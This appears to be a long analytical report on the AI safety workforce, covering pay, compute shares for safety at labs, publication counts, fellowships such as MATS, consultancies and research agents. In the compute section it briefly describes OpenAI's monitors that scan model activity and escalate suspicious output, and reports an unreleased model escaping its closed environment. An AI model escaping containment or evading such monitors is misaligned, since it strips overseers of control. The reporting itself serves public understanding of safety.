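The wider market for AI skills shows how employers combine pay with other benefits. In *Pay and Beyond*, Castaneda, Bone and Stephany (2026) studied almost ten million American job adverts from 2018 to 2025. They counted a post as an AI job if its advert named at least one of 279 AI skills, and they searched the adverts for six benefits: parental leave, remote work, an inclusive culture, health and well-being schemes, paid leave and help with tuition fees. They compared AI jobs with other jobs in the same industry, state and year that required similar education and experience.

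By the end of 2025, nearly 3.5% of job adverts asked for AI skills, up from 1–1.5% before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. AI jobs paid almost 30% more than comparable jobs, but the pay estimate covers only the 36% or so of adverts that gave a salary.

Adverts for AI jobs were more likely to mention remote work, parental leave and an inclusive culture, even after the researchers controlled for salary, but no more likely to mention paid leave or tuition. Apart from parental leave, employers were mostly adding the cheaper benefits. Describing a workplace as inclusive costs an employer very little and does not commit it to anything specific.

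To find out whether benefits replaced pay or came on top of it, Castaneda and colleagues estimated an equation of this form:

log(salary) = β₀ + β₁ × AI + β₂ × benefit + β₃ × (AI × benefit) + controls

"AI" is 1 for an AI job and 0 for any other, and "benefit" is 1 if the advert mentions the benefit. If β₃ is positive, AI jobs with the benefit have a larger pay premium than AI jobs without it. If β₃ is negative, the benefit partly replaces pay. With invented values of 0.26 for β₁ and −0.05 for β₃, an AI job would pay 30% more than a comparable non-AI job if neither offers the benefit, and 23% more if both do.

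Before generative AI, the largest companies tended to offer AI specialists both high pay and good benefits, while small firms used some benefits to make up for lower pay. After 2022 this difference mostly disappeared, and remote work became the most consistent substitute for pay among firms of all sizes.

That puts employers with sensitive work at a disadvantage. METR wants its technical staff in the office three to five days a week, and OpenAI's investigators work on site. Castaneda and colleagues cite research in which American technology workers would, on average, accept 25% less pay for a remote or hybrid job. For someone with that preference, a fully on-site job has to pay $400,000 to match a remote one at $300,000. Some of the high pay in security may therefore compensate for working in a guarded office rather than reflect a shortage of specialists.

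The study cannot measure this for the labs. Its definition of an AI job is broad enough to include a marketing post that mentions machine learning. It also sorts firms by how many adverts they posted in 2018, before Anthropic existed. An advert shows what an employer chose to mention, which may differ from what its staff receive.

### The case against star salaries

Sanders and Schneier object to the bidding. They argue that huge offers to individuals rest on the old software legend of the "10x engineer", who supposedly achieves ten times as much as a colleague. They say science depends on teams and on institutions that outlast any one member. They cite a study of papers published between 1900 and 2011, which found that work by larger teams had more impact, even after accounting for self-citation.

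They also worry that the bidding harms universities. In a model they cite, built from nearly seven million papers, highly cited scholars about five years into their careers were 100 times as likely to leave for industry within a year as scholars with ten years' experience and average citations. Universities lose future discoveries and people who could criticise the companies from outside.

They advise universities and mission-driven laboratories to stay out of the contest. Instead, these institutions should raise pay for graduate students and junior researchers, limit pay growth for famous professors, and offer intellectual freedom and public purpose to attract people. As support for the idea that this could work, they cite evidence that industry jobs that allow publication pay roughly 20% less, close to the 25% that Stern found among biologists.

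The best reply is that a star researcher can be worth the pay to the company that hires one. Suppose a lab spends $50 billion a year on computing. A researcher who makes that computing 0.125% more productive saves the lab $62.5 million, which equals one year of Meta's reported offer. The gain is large because one idea can improve every machine the company runs, even if the researcher needs a large team to put it into practice. The evidence on team size does not contradict this, because large teams may produce influential papers partly because strong researchers attract colleagues and money.

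Restraint on pay also has drawbacks when rivals do not share it. METR is the kind of mission-driven institution that Sanders and Schneier have in mind, yet it has raised its salaries to match the labs'. An evaluator that refused to do so would keep people with a very strong sense of purpose, but could lose those with children, debts or an offer of shares from a lab. Even a strong institution can lose its best-known people. Sanders and Schneier praise Google DeepMind's work on protein structure as an institutional success, but John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for it, left for Anthropic in 2026.

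This reply is an argument that star salaries make sense for one company. It doesn't show that they are good for the field, because a company will pay for any advantage over its rivals, even one that comes only from hiring a researcher away from them. On this point Sanders and Schneier have the better argument. At the earlier illustrative cost of $1 million per specialist, $62.5 million a year would pay for 62 safety researchers, who would probably do more to reduce risk than one star doing capabilities work. But a lab could hire that many only if 62 suitable people were available. If only ten were, the rest of the money would go into bidding up their pay unless the lab spent it on training more people.

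## Shares of computing, spending and publications

Safety researchers need computing power as well as salaries, because many of their experiments involve running or training models. At OpenAI, researchers apply to senior executives for computing "credits", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). People close to the company said that executives often refused requests from researchers who did not work on language models, or gave them too few credits to test their ideas.

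For its November 2026 report *Research acceleration*, OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their AI coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Losing 30% of their computing power therefore seemed about as bad to them as losing 40% of their colleagues. A safety team with no vacancies may still be short of computing power, which it needs just as much as staff.

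### Anthropic's week in July

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed that labs measure how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee AI agents, and how labs divide their computing power. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), Anthropic reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development (R&D) from 13 to 20 July went to safety. In R&D led by AI agents, safety's share was about 12%.

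Anthropic's safety category included alignment, interpretability and evaluations. Soni reported in the Reuters story *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic classed computing as capabilities when the work advanced safety and capabilities equally. Anthropic therefore called its figures conservative. For example, if such mixed work used another 10% of R&D computing, splitting it evenly between the two categories would raise safety's share from 6% to 11%.

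The 6% figure includes the work behind the 12% figure, so safety's share of the remaining R&D must be below 6%. By August, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's R&D work, meaning it could complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. If AI-led work also used 26% of R&D compute, safety's share of the rest would be just under 4%.

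One week is too short a period for measuring safety's share of a lab's computing, because large training runs start and stop. Suppose a lab's safety teams use 60 units of computing every week. In a week when the lab uses 600 units for R&D, safety's share is 10%. If a large training run adds 900 units, the share falls to 4%, even though the safety teams still use 60 units.

Anthropic has also changed its plans since July. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It had already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from capabilities teams, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others. The second group is nearly as large as the entire safety staff of 119 that Glass.ai found at Anthropic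 in March, although some of the group will work on security.

Both changes should raise safety's share of computing. The extra staff will run more safety experiments, and the delay keeps a very large training run out of the total for at least six weeks. A measurement taken in December could make Anthropic look more committed to safety than one taken in February, during that run.

Even a fair average might be low for good reason. Anthropic noted that safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model, and that some of it depends more on human expertise. To train a model, a lab has to process enormous amounts of data, often on thousands of chips for weeks. An interpretability researcher can study the finished model repeatedly without retraining it. But some safety experiments need a lot of computing, such as those that compare training methods by training several models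 from scratch.

In the hypothetical lab described earlier, safety staff were 15% of the people who worked on models. If they used 6% of R&D compute, each would have about a third as much as a capabilities colleague. That would be a serious handicap if both groups ran similar experiments, but not if most of the capabilities compute went into one training run that everyone depended on. Distinguishing the two cases would require knowing how often the lab turns down its safety teams' requests for compute.

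Computing is also an imperfect measure of progress. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in December that much of the recent improvement in AI came from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report. Training most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations. If an experiment that uses little computing can make models much more capable, a similar one might make them much safer.

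### Figures from other labs

No other lab appears to have published a comparable figure. OpenAI did say in August that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its computing, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. The 20% is extra computing on top of what the monitored models use, and it varies with the task. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* pointed out that this does not mean a fifth of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers are devoted to safety.

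OpenAI requires this monitoring when it uses reinforcement learning to train its more capable models, and when it tests those models with tools. Detectors that need little compute scan the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to AI agents for a closer look. If the monitored activity made up 30% of R&D compute, the monitoring would add 6% to the total. Anthropic's safety share is also 6%, but it covers research, while OpenAI's added compute would go to supervising its own models.

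OpenAI found that the number of working weeks its researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. The growth came partly from new recruits and partly from researchers who switched fields. It sped up after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models.

This 77% growth is much faster than the 21% a year that McAleese estimated for the whole field, and about the same as the 78% growth that OpenAI planned for its entire workforce between March and the end of the year. The periods don't match exactly, but OpenAI's safety effort may have grown about as fast as the company. Safety's share remains unknown, because 77% growth could mean a rise from 100 working weeks to 177 or from 1,000 to 1,770.

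The labs' figures would be easier to compare if every lab used the same method. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic chose to measure computing partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to verify it. Each company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it and with what code and data. It would sort the jobs into capabilities work and other work, then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals.

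In their invented example of a disclosure, 64% of a company's computing goes to capabilities R&D, 4% to other R&D, and 4% to programs that check for misuse. Most of the rest serves customers or sits idle. Other R&D is 5.9% of all R&D computing, very close to Anthropic's real figure. The company could therefore report spending 4%, 6% or 8% of its computing on safety, depending on whether it counts the misuse checks and whether it divides by all computing or only by R&D.

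A company can also raise the percentage without doing more safety research. In a second example, where the company has agreed to slow down, capabilities work takes only 20% of computing. If other R&D stayed at 4% of computing, its share of all R&D would rise to about 17%. Anthropic expects its own numbers to shift if labs coordinate to slow frontier model development, so anyone tracking them would need the absolute amount of safety computing as well as the share.

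Dean and Larsen would count anything that helps capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. This is stricter than Anthropic's rule, which seems to count mainly safety-related projects as safety work even if they help capabilities a little. Anthropic's 6% safety share would probably be lower under the stricter rule. Dean and Larsen think auditors could limit errors to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. That may be accurate enough to confirm a large cut in capabilities work, which is their main aim, but an error of six percentage points would be as large as Anthropic's whole safety share.

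### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to look for ways to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. It said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the problem over the next four years.

OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing it had "secured to date" in July 2023, not a fifth of all the computing it would later have. If it had secured 100,000 chips by then and later had a million, the promised 20,000 would be 2% of its total. OpenAI also did not explain how it would spread the computing over the four years, so a team that received very little in the first year could not prove that the company had broken its promise.

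The team seems to have received little computing power. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that its computing budget never came close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote that month that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year into the four-year plan. Without published records of what the team used, outsiders have to rely on these accounts from people who were unhappy with the company.

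No public commitment of the same kind has replaced the pledge. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that in August 2026 OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its closed environment. The monitoring rule's advantage over the pledge is that the resources it needs grow automatically as OpenAI trains larger models, while a fixed number of chips becomes less significant every year. But monitoring mostly catches bad behaviour in the models OpenAI already has, whereas the Superalignment team was supposed to solve a problem that did not yet exist.

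### What the labs publish

Outsiders can count publications without a lab's help. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's online index. The OpenAI posts went back to 2016, the Anthropic posts to 2021, and the DeepMind papers only to 2023.

Finke gave the titles to a Gemini language model and asked how likely each one was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. The analysis then rounded each probability of safety to yes or no and fitted a separate curve for each company to show how safety's share changed over time. Rounding can distort the result. If ten titles each have a 40% chance of being about safety, about four should be safety papers, but the method counts none.

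Safety's share clearly fell at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety-minded lab mostly dated from around 2023, and that someone judging only by current output might rank it equal to OpenAI.

The samples are too small to rank the companies with much confidence. OpenAI published 59 posts, or about six a year. If a company publishes ten posts in a year and four are about safety, the 90% confidence interval for the underlying share is roughly 15% to 65%. Finke acknowledged that the companies' intervals overlapped or nearly did.

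A company's blog contains the work it wants the public to notice, while a paper index is closer to a full catalogue. Finke therefore thought DeepMind's share was a better guide to how its researchers spent their time than the other two companies' shares. Anthropic's share could have fallen simply because the company had begun to write more about products such as Claude Code, its programming tool.

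Readers raised further problems when Finke posted *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* on a discussion forum. One pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment blog, which the analysis had missed. If Anthropic moved more of its safety posts there over time, that alone could produce the downward trend. Finke agreed to add the blog to a later version.

Another reader objected that labs rarely publish the research that improves their best models. Labs are freer to publish safety work and, in DeepMind's case, much science that has little to do with language models. Suppose a lab has 20 safety projects and 180 capabilities projects. If it publishes all of the safety projects and 20 of the capabilities projects, half of its publications will be about safety, although safety is only a tenth of its projects. Finke had expected successful capabilities research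 to be published after about six months, but the reader replied that it mostly stays secret. This is a more serious problem than the missing blog, because more public data would not fix it.

Universities publish more openly than the labs, so publication counts may be a better measure of the whole field than of the labs. Recent counts are hard to find. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated in 2024 that about 2% of AI research articles published between 2017 and 2022 concerned safety. This estimate is too old to describe research in 2026 and, like all of these figures, depends on what counts as safety.

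### When safety work tracks capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested their suspicion that scores on many AI safety benchmarks (standard tests) improve whenever models become more capable. If so, a company could present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, which they called "safetywashing".

Ren and colleagues began with models' scores on capabilities benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Models that did well on one usually did well on the others, so the researchers could use principal component analysis, a statistical method, to combine the scores into a single capabilities score for each model. That score captured about 71% of the variation among the 26 chat models in the study. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

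Ren and colleagues used Spearman's correlation, which is 100% if two rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. For example, if two rankings of four models differ only in the order of the bottom two, the correlation is 80%. They treated anything under 40% as low. Pairs of capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%, so a safety benchmark that correlates that strongly with capabilities is hardly distinct from a capabilities test.

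| Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | How well a language model rates the answers to 80 conversation questions | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| LMSYS Chatbot Arena | Which of two anonymous models' answers people prefer | 62.1% | 61.5% |

Both benchmarks were common measures of alignment with human preferences. The results suggest that a lab could have improved its alignment scores just by training a larger model. A low correlation would have proved only that a benchmark measured something other than general capability, not that it was good.

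Many alignment researchers would reply that these benchmarks miss the failures they care about. A model may keep its skills in an unfamiliar situation but pursue the wrong goal there, and a test of how much people like its answers would not reveal this. Ren and colleagues accepted that such failures might persist as models improved, but said existing alignment benchmarks did not measure them well. Their evidence is therefore stronger against the benchmarks than against alignment research. It is also from 2024, and researchers have since written many tests of deception and other behaviour that might get worse as models become more capable.

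The overlap between safety and capability work still affects every share in this section. A language model given only titles is likely to classify a paper about training models to follow human preferences as safety research, even if the work mainly made a chatbot more useful. If a third of Anthropic's safety computing had gone to work that mostly improved capability, a stricter count would reduce the 6% to 4%.

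### Salaries and data centres

The gap is widest between the cost of safety researchers and the cost of data centres. Large technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and equipment in 2026. If each of the 1,100 people in McAleese's count of the safety field cost $1 million a year, the total would be $1.1 billion, well under 1% of that spending. This estimate is probably too high, since many of them work for nonprofits and universities.

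Most AI data centres are not for frontier research. OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and all the leading labs together probably used less than half. Much of the labs' computing served customers. Spending on a data centre also buys years of use, whereas a salary pays for one year's work.

Leaving out the computing that safety researchers use causes the largest distortion. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi) includes a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, one of which concerns Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing. The 119 safety staff that Glass.ai found would cost $119 million a year at $1 million each. The table below starts with those two figures and makes the comparison fairer one step at a time. It assumes that the deals last five years and that half of the computing goes to R&D.

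| Comparison | Computing | Safety | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the deals against one year of safety pay | $500 billion | $0.12 billion | 4,200 to 1 |
| One year of the deals | $100 billion | $0.12 billion | 840 to 1 |
| R&D computing only | $50 billion | $0.12 billion | 420 to 1 |
| Safety's 6% of R&D computing moved to the safety side | $47 billion | $3.1 billion | 15 to 1 |

The last ratio would barely change if it included the pay of capabilities researchers, because computing costs so much more than people. The 15 to 1 ratio compares two kinds of research, while the 4,200 to 1 ratio mostly reflects the price of chips. A gap of 15 to 1 is still large and may alarm someone who thinks AI is very dangerous.

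On the same assumptions, each of the 119 safety staff would have about $25 million of computing a year. Doubling the team and giving the new staff as much computing each would cost an extra $3.1 billion a year, of which only $119 million would be pay. Many of the new staff would need far less computing, especially those who write policies or investigate misuse. But for those who train models, a lab's willingness to pay high salaries is a poor guide to how many it can afford to equip.

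## Trials of new supply: consultancies, training programmes and AI agents

A lab with money for salaries and computing still has to find people to hire. They might come from other industries or training programmes, or AI agents might do some of the work instead.

### Researchers inside consulting firms

IT consultancies sell technical work by the hour, so a safety organisation that can't recruit researchers could try to contract them from these firms. Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026), in *How much technical talent is there?*, set out to count the suitable people at these consultancies. Coefficient Giving, a funder of AI safety work, paid for the study.

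The team screened 2,121 organisations and kept 403 that offered machine learning consulting, with about 3.27 million employees in total. It looked for people who could train a language model from scratch, turn a written method into working code and find out why a training run had gone wrong. People who only adapted ready-made models did not qualify.

The central estimate was 1,121 suitable people, or about one employee in 2,900, with an 80% interval from 252 to 3,165.

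| Size of firm | Firms | Suitable people (central estimate) | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 employees | 284 | 166 | 2.6% |
| 100–999 | 76 | 398 | 1.7% |
| 1,000–9,999 | 23 | 154 | 0.2% |
| 10,000 or more | 20 | 401 | about 0.01% |

The total is nearly twice McAleese's count of 600 technical safety specialists worldwide. But the people in the total already have jobs, and the study did not measure whether they wanted to work on safety.

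The estimate is also less reliable than it looks. Two reviewers sorted 585 LinkedIn profiles by hand, and the team used the results to test keyword searches and language models that could sort the rest. The combined method correctly identified 79% of suitable people and rejected about 93% of the others. When suitable people are rare, these error rates can produce more wrong matches than correct ones. In a firm of 1,000 people where ten qualify, the method would select about eight of the ten, along with 73 of the other 990.

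To correct for this, Schons and colleagues had to assume in advance how common such people were, from 10% of staff at the smallest firms to 0.1% at the largest. They then adjusted those assumptions using the profiles. When they tried the method on AI labs, it gave Anthropic 9 research staff out of 2,000, which is clearly wrong. They attributed the error to using assumptions designed for consultancies and to not having had a language model read individual Anthropic profiles.

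The missing readings can't fully explain this. At OpenAI, three language models read the profiles, and each accepted between 397 and 845 of 6,500 people. The final estimate was still only 96, not far above the 65 implied by the starting assumption of 1%. The assumptions may suit consultancies better, but they strongly influence the answer. The figure for the 20 largest firms is especially weak, because most were too big for the team to have language models read their staff's profiles.

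### The three-day trial

A CV can't show whether someone will do good work, so in July and August 2025 the same researchers tested eight firms. They had approached 97 companies, including 57 that were not on their list of consultancies, and 20 had applied. Each of the eight supplied the equivalent of two full-time people for three days.

The task was unlearning, which means making a trained model lose particular knowledge, such as how to build a weapon. Each team had to apply an existing unlearning algorithm to one portion of the data after another, then add the result to a set of programs for testing unlearning methods. Two machine learning researchers scored the work, giving the most weight to technical correctness (40%) and to whether the experiments were rigorous and repeatable (25%).

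Three firms scored above 90% and earned a recommendation for technical safety work. Two scored between 50% and 70% and earned a conditional recommendation, and three failed. Two firms worked for free, and the others charged $45 to $350 an hour, which would be $90,000 to $700,000 per person over a 2,000-hour year. Even the most expensive firm would therefore cost less than the $1 million a year assumed earlier for a specialist at a lab.

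With only eight firms, the true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 90%. The firms also volunteered, and a company hoping for a contract is likely to send its best people. No researchers from labs or universities did the task for comparison. The task was a single short exercise with clear instructions, so a good score is weak evidence that a team could handle months of open-ended research.

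Even the highly competent consultancies in the trial wanted an outsider, such as a senior alignment researcher, to set the goals and take responsibility for the research direction. A funder could buy skilled labour from these firms, but each contract would therefore take up some of a senior safety researcher's time. Smaller firms also tended to have little spare capacity, while larger ones wanted contracts above a minimum size.

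Schons and colleagues gave the same task to AI agents running on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, with help from a member of METR's staff. Each model made eight attempts and failed all of them, scoring 30% to 40%. The agents mostly wrote usable code and coherent reports, but few completed any unlearning, and none ran the final evaluation.

### Places, costs and later jobs

Training programmes try to create new specialists. One of the best known, MATS, pairs people who want to enter AI safety with experienced researchers for about three months, mainly in Berkeley and London. MATS says it had trained 446 fellows in four years when it advertised its summer 2026 programme. It has since moved to three cohorts a year.

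Far more people apply to MATS than it can take. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) tracks the summer 2026 applicants.

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed a first screening by a language model | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the stage of applying to particular mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Received a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
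| Made at least one mentor's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship that does not require a doctorate or previous machine learning experience, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026). In earlier cohorts, 25% to 50% of fellows received full-time offers from the company, according to Anthropic, and over 80% of one cohort produced papers.

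The table below estimates what each programme pays or provides per fellow, using its published weekly or monthly rates where it gives no total. It leaves out housing, travel, administration and the mentors' time. The MATS figures for winter 2027 come from MATS and apply to its technical tracks.

| Programme | Length | Stipend | Computing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $15,000 | $12,000 | $27,000 |
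| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | about $17,000 | up to $43,000 | up to $60,000 |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | about $67,000 | about $60,000 | about $127,000 |

MATS's maximum computing budget for each winter fellow is more than three times what it offered each summer fellow, while the stipend has hardly changed. Even a beginner's computing can now cost more than their pay.

If between a quarter and a half of Anthropic's fellows get an offer, the company spends roughly $250,000 to $510,000 per offer. That is less than it costs to employ one specialist for a year, and the company has already watched each recruit work for four months. The fellows earn less than Anthropic's permanent researchers while they learn, as Becker's theory predicts. MATS fits the theory less well because charitable funders pay costs that would otherwise fall on employers or trainees.

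MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security, and around 10% have co-founded start-ups in the field. The 80% would be about 357 people, equal to about a third of the 1,100 specialists in McAleese's count. Some of them would have entered the field anyway, so the programme added fewer than 357.

The detailed evidence on alumni's later jobs is poor. MATS (2026) analysed a 2025 survey of 123 alumni, but people who had done well were probably more likely to reply. The breakdown by cohort is also hard to believe. It puts 94% of the 18 respondents from one recent cohort at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab, which is possible only if the two categories overlap almost completely. MATS's written summary gives a lower range for safety organisations: 50% to 80% or more.

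The survey is more useful for showing how the programme helped. Respondents mentioned better research or technical skills most often (32 times), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from proving to employers that a person is good. This supports Acemoglu and Pischke's point that outside employers struggle to judge what a worker has learned.

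Fellows usually continue training after the first three months. MATS offers a further 6 to 12 months of funding, and accepted roughly 80% of applicants for this extension in recent cohorts, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*. Pivotal, a nine-week fellowship in London with about 25 people per cohort, granted about 90% of extension requests in its last round. Many fellows may therefore train for a year or more before an employer has to decide whether to hire them.

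### Training for security, and for capabilities

AI security has few such programmes. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published evidence on hiring in the field, cites an analysis of vacancies on the careers site 80,000 Hours, which found that nearly half of the jobs at AI labs required information security skills.

For the security track of its fellowship, Anthropic looks for people who have tested systems by breaking into them, found new software flaws or earned bug bounties. Mentors include Nicholas Carlini, a researcher known for attacks on machine learning systems. But the company cannot sponsor visas for fellows, and the requirement that they already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada excludes many foreign specialists.

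Anthropic's fellowship began as a programme for AI safety research. Citing its success, the company has added tracks in reinforcement learning and in the performance of machine learning systems, and it calls some of the new projects "capabilities-focused". Applicants to any track are considered for all of them by default, though Anthropic plans to separate the applications. The fellowship can now lead to capabilities work as well as safety work. Because the two require very similar skills, a funder that trains machine learning researchers for safety cannot be sure which of them it is paying for.

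### Rejected applicants beside empty posts

Safety fellowships of all kinds will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. That is about twice as many people as McAleese found in the entire field. If the field keeps growing by 25% a year, it will add about 275 posts, enough for one graduate in eight. The share could be higher because McAleese's count left out many university researchers, some people complete several fellowships, and departures also open posts. But even with another 275 openings, three-quarters of the graduates would have to look elsewhere.

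Yet organisations say they can't fill senior posts. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They described a field with plenty of talented juniors and too few experienced people to supervise them. A senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers, so organisations with money to hire still look for people who need almost no supervision.

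When mentors are scarce, more applicants do not increase the number of people trained. Suppose 100 mentors can each take two juniors. There are 200 places whether 2,000 or 20,000 people apply, and each extra mentor adds two more. If a quarter of the juniors are ready to mentor others after four years, each group of 200 will eventually add 50 mentors, and so 100 places a year. The delay resembles the one in the cobweb model, except that the number of places depends on how many people the field trained years earlier, which higher pay today cannot change.

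A different problem may be that programmes are bad at choosing applicants. MATS (2026) found that, across three MATS cohorts, information from application forms explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. Scores on a standard coding test helped predict who would get in but had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings.

Coding skill may still matter, because mentors rated only the fellows who got in, and most of those had probably done well on the test. A small gap between two strong programmers may not matter, even if a much weaker one would have failed. But the findings suggest that many applicants MATS rejects would perform as well as some it accepts. About 680 applicants reached the stage of choosing mentors but received no offer.

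*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, which is puzzling if good applicants are plentiful. One explanation is that few applicants meet the standard. Another is that the standard is high because supervision is scarce. A mentor with two places may take one very independent fellow and leave the other place empty, since a struggling fellow could take up most of the mentor's week. A shortage of mentors could therefore lead to both rejected applicants and empty places.

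Employers respond by relying on people they trust. Teichman's interviewees put most weight on having worked with a candidate, or on a recommendation from a respected colleague. They found ordinary academic references of little use because "every professor says their students are brilliant". Relying on trusted contacts is a sensible way to avoid mistakes, but it favours people who already know someone in the field. Some organisations suggested four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people, though research output would fall. Others wanted longer trials, because even three months can be too short to tell an independent researcher from one who works well only under close guidance.

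There are other bottlenecks besides mentors. Some large organisations had the capacity to take more staff but could not get internal approval for the posts. The labs fill many of the jobs building safety measures into products with their own engineers, because outsiders have not worked with the company's code. A fellowship does little to prepare someone for those jobs.

Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support careers in AI safety, think one of the largest shortages is of generalists, such as programme managers, chiefs of staff and founders. Existing fellowships steer ambitious people towards research even when it doesn't suit them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* adds that one good head of operations might let an organisation hire several more researchers, and that a good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher. If so, a field short of mentors could get more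 from each one if managers took over part of the supervision.

These organisations all have an interest in the answer. MATS raises money to train researchers, and Kairos and Constellation wrote while announcing a residency for generalists. The consultancies had no such interest, yet they also wanted a senior researcher to direct them. The shortage of experienced people is therefore the best supported of these explanations, at least for technical research.

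### What agents can do at the labs

The models that failed the unlearning task are now well out of date. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR later found Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what METR's tests could measure. The best evidence on newer agents comes from the labs that use them.

OpenAI reported that its agents, working without help, completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success depended heavily on the kind of task. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the same study.

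| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code to run models for users | 25% |

The fourth row matters most for safety because building good environments, which are simulated settings for training or testing a model, is a large part of an evaluator's job. Agents still fail at building them about 70% of the time.

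OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). An agent that can do 80% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones would complete 24% of its tasks if a fifth were easy and 45% if half were easy, even though the agent itself had not improved. The completion rate could also understate improvement, since researchers who trust their agents may give them harder work.

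OpenAI's researchers value the agents. In one internal poll, 27 of 28 preferred the company's newest model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024. The median researcher used $2,400 of agent work a day in October, at list prices. Over 250 working days that would be $600,000, more than the top advertised salary of $500,000 for the company's safety researchers. OpenAI pays less than list price to run its own models, but the estimate gives a sense of how much work researchers now hand over to agents.

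The amount of work agents do is a poor guide to their results. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, said the agents produced more than three days of research output for each day of human work. But OpenAI's *The work now within reach* gives the figure as 3.1 days of agent effort, and an agent can spend a day on work that has to be thrown away. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that tasks that look finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct.

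Agents also contribute more labour than ideas. When OpenAI's safety monitoring and post-training researchers named the main ideas behind the company's two latest models, they credited all of them to people. But some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas for the newer model with Codex. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

Anthropic instead measures how much of its research and development Claude leads. That share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, with humans involved in all the measured work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude investigate how staff carried them out. A separate Claude model then rated how automated each kind of task was. Because Claude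 was judging its own share of the work, the estimate could be biased in either direction. But the rise is too large to be just a grading error, provided that the method stayed the same.

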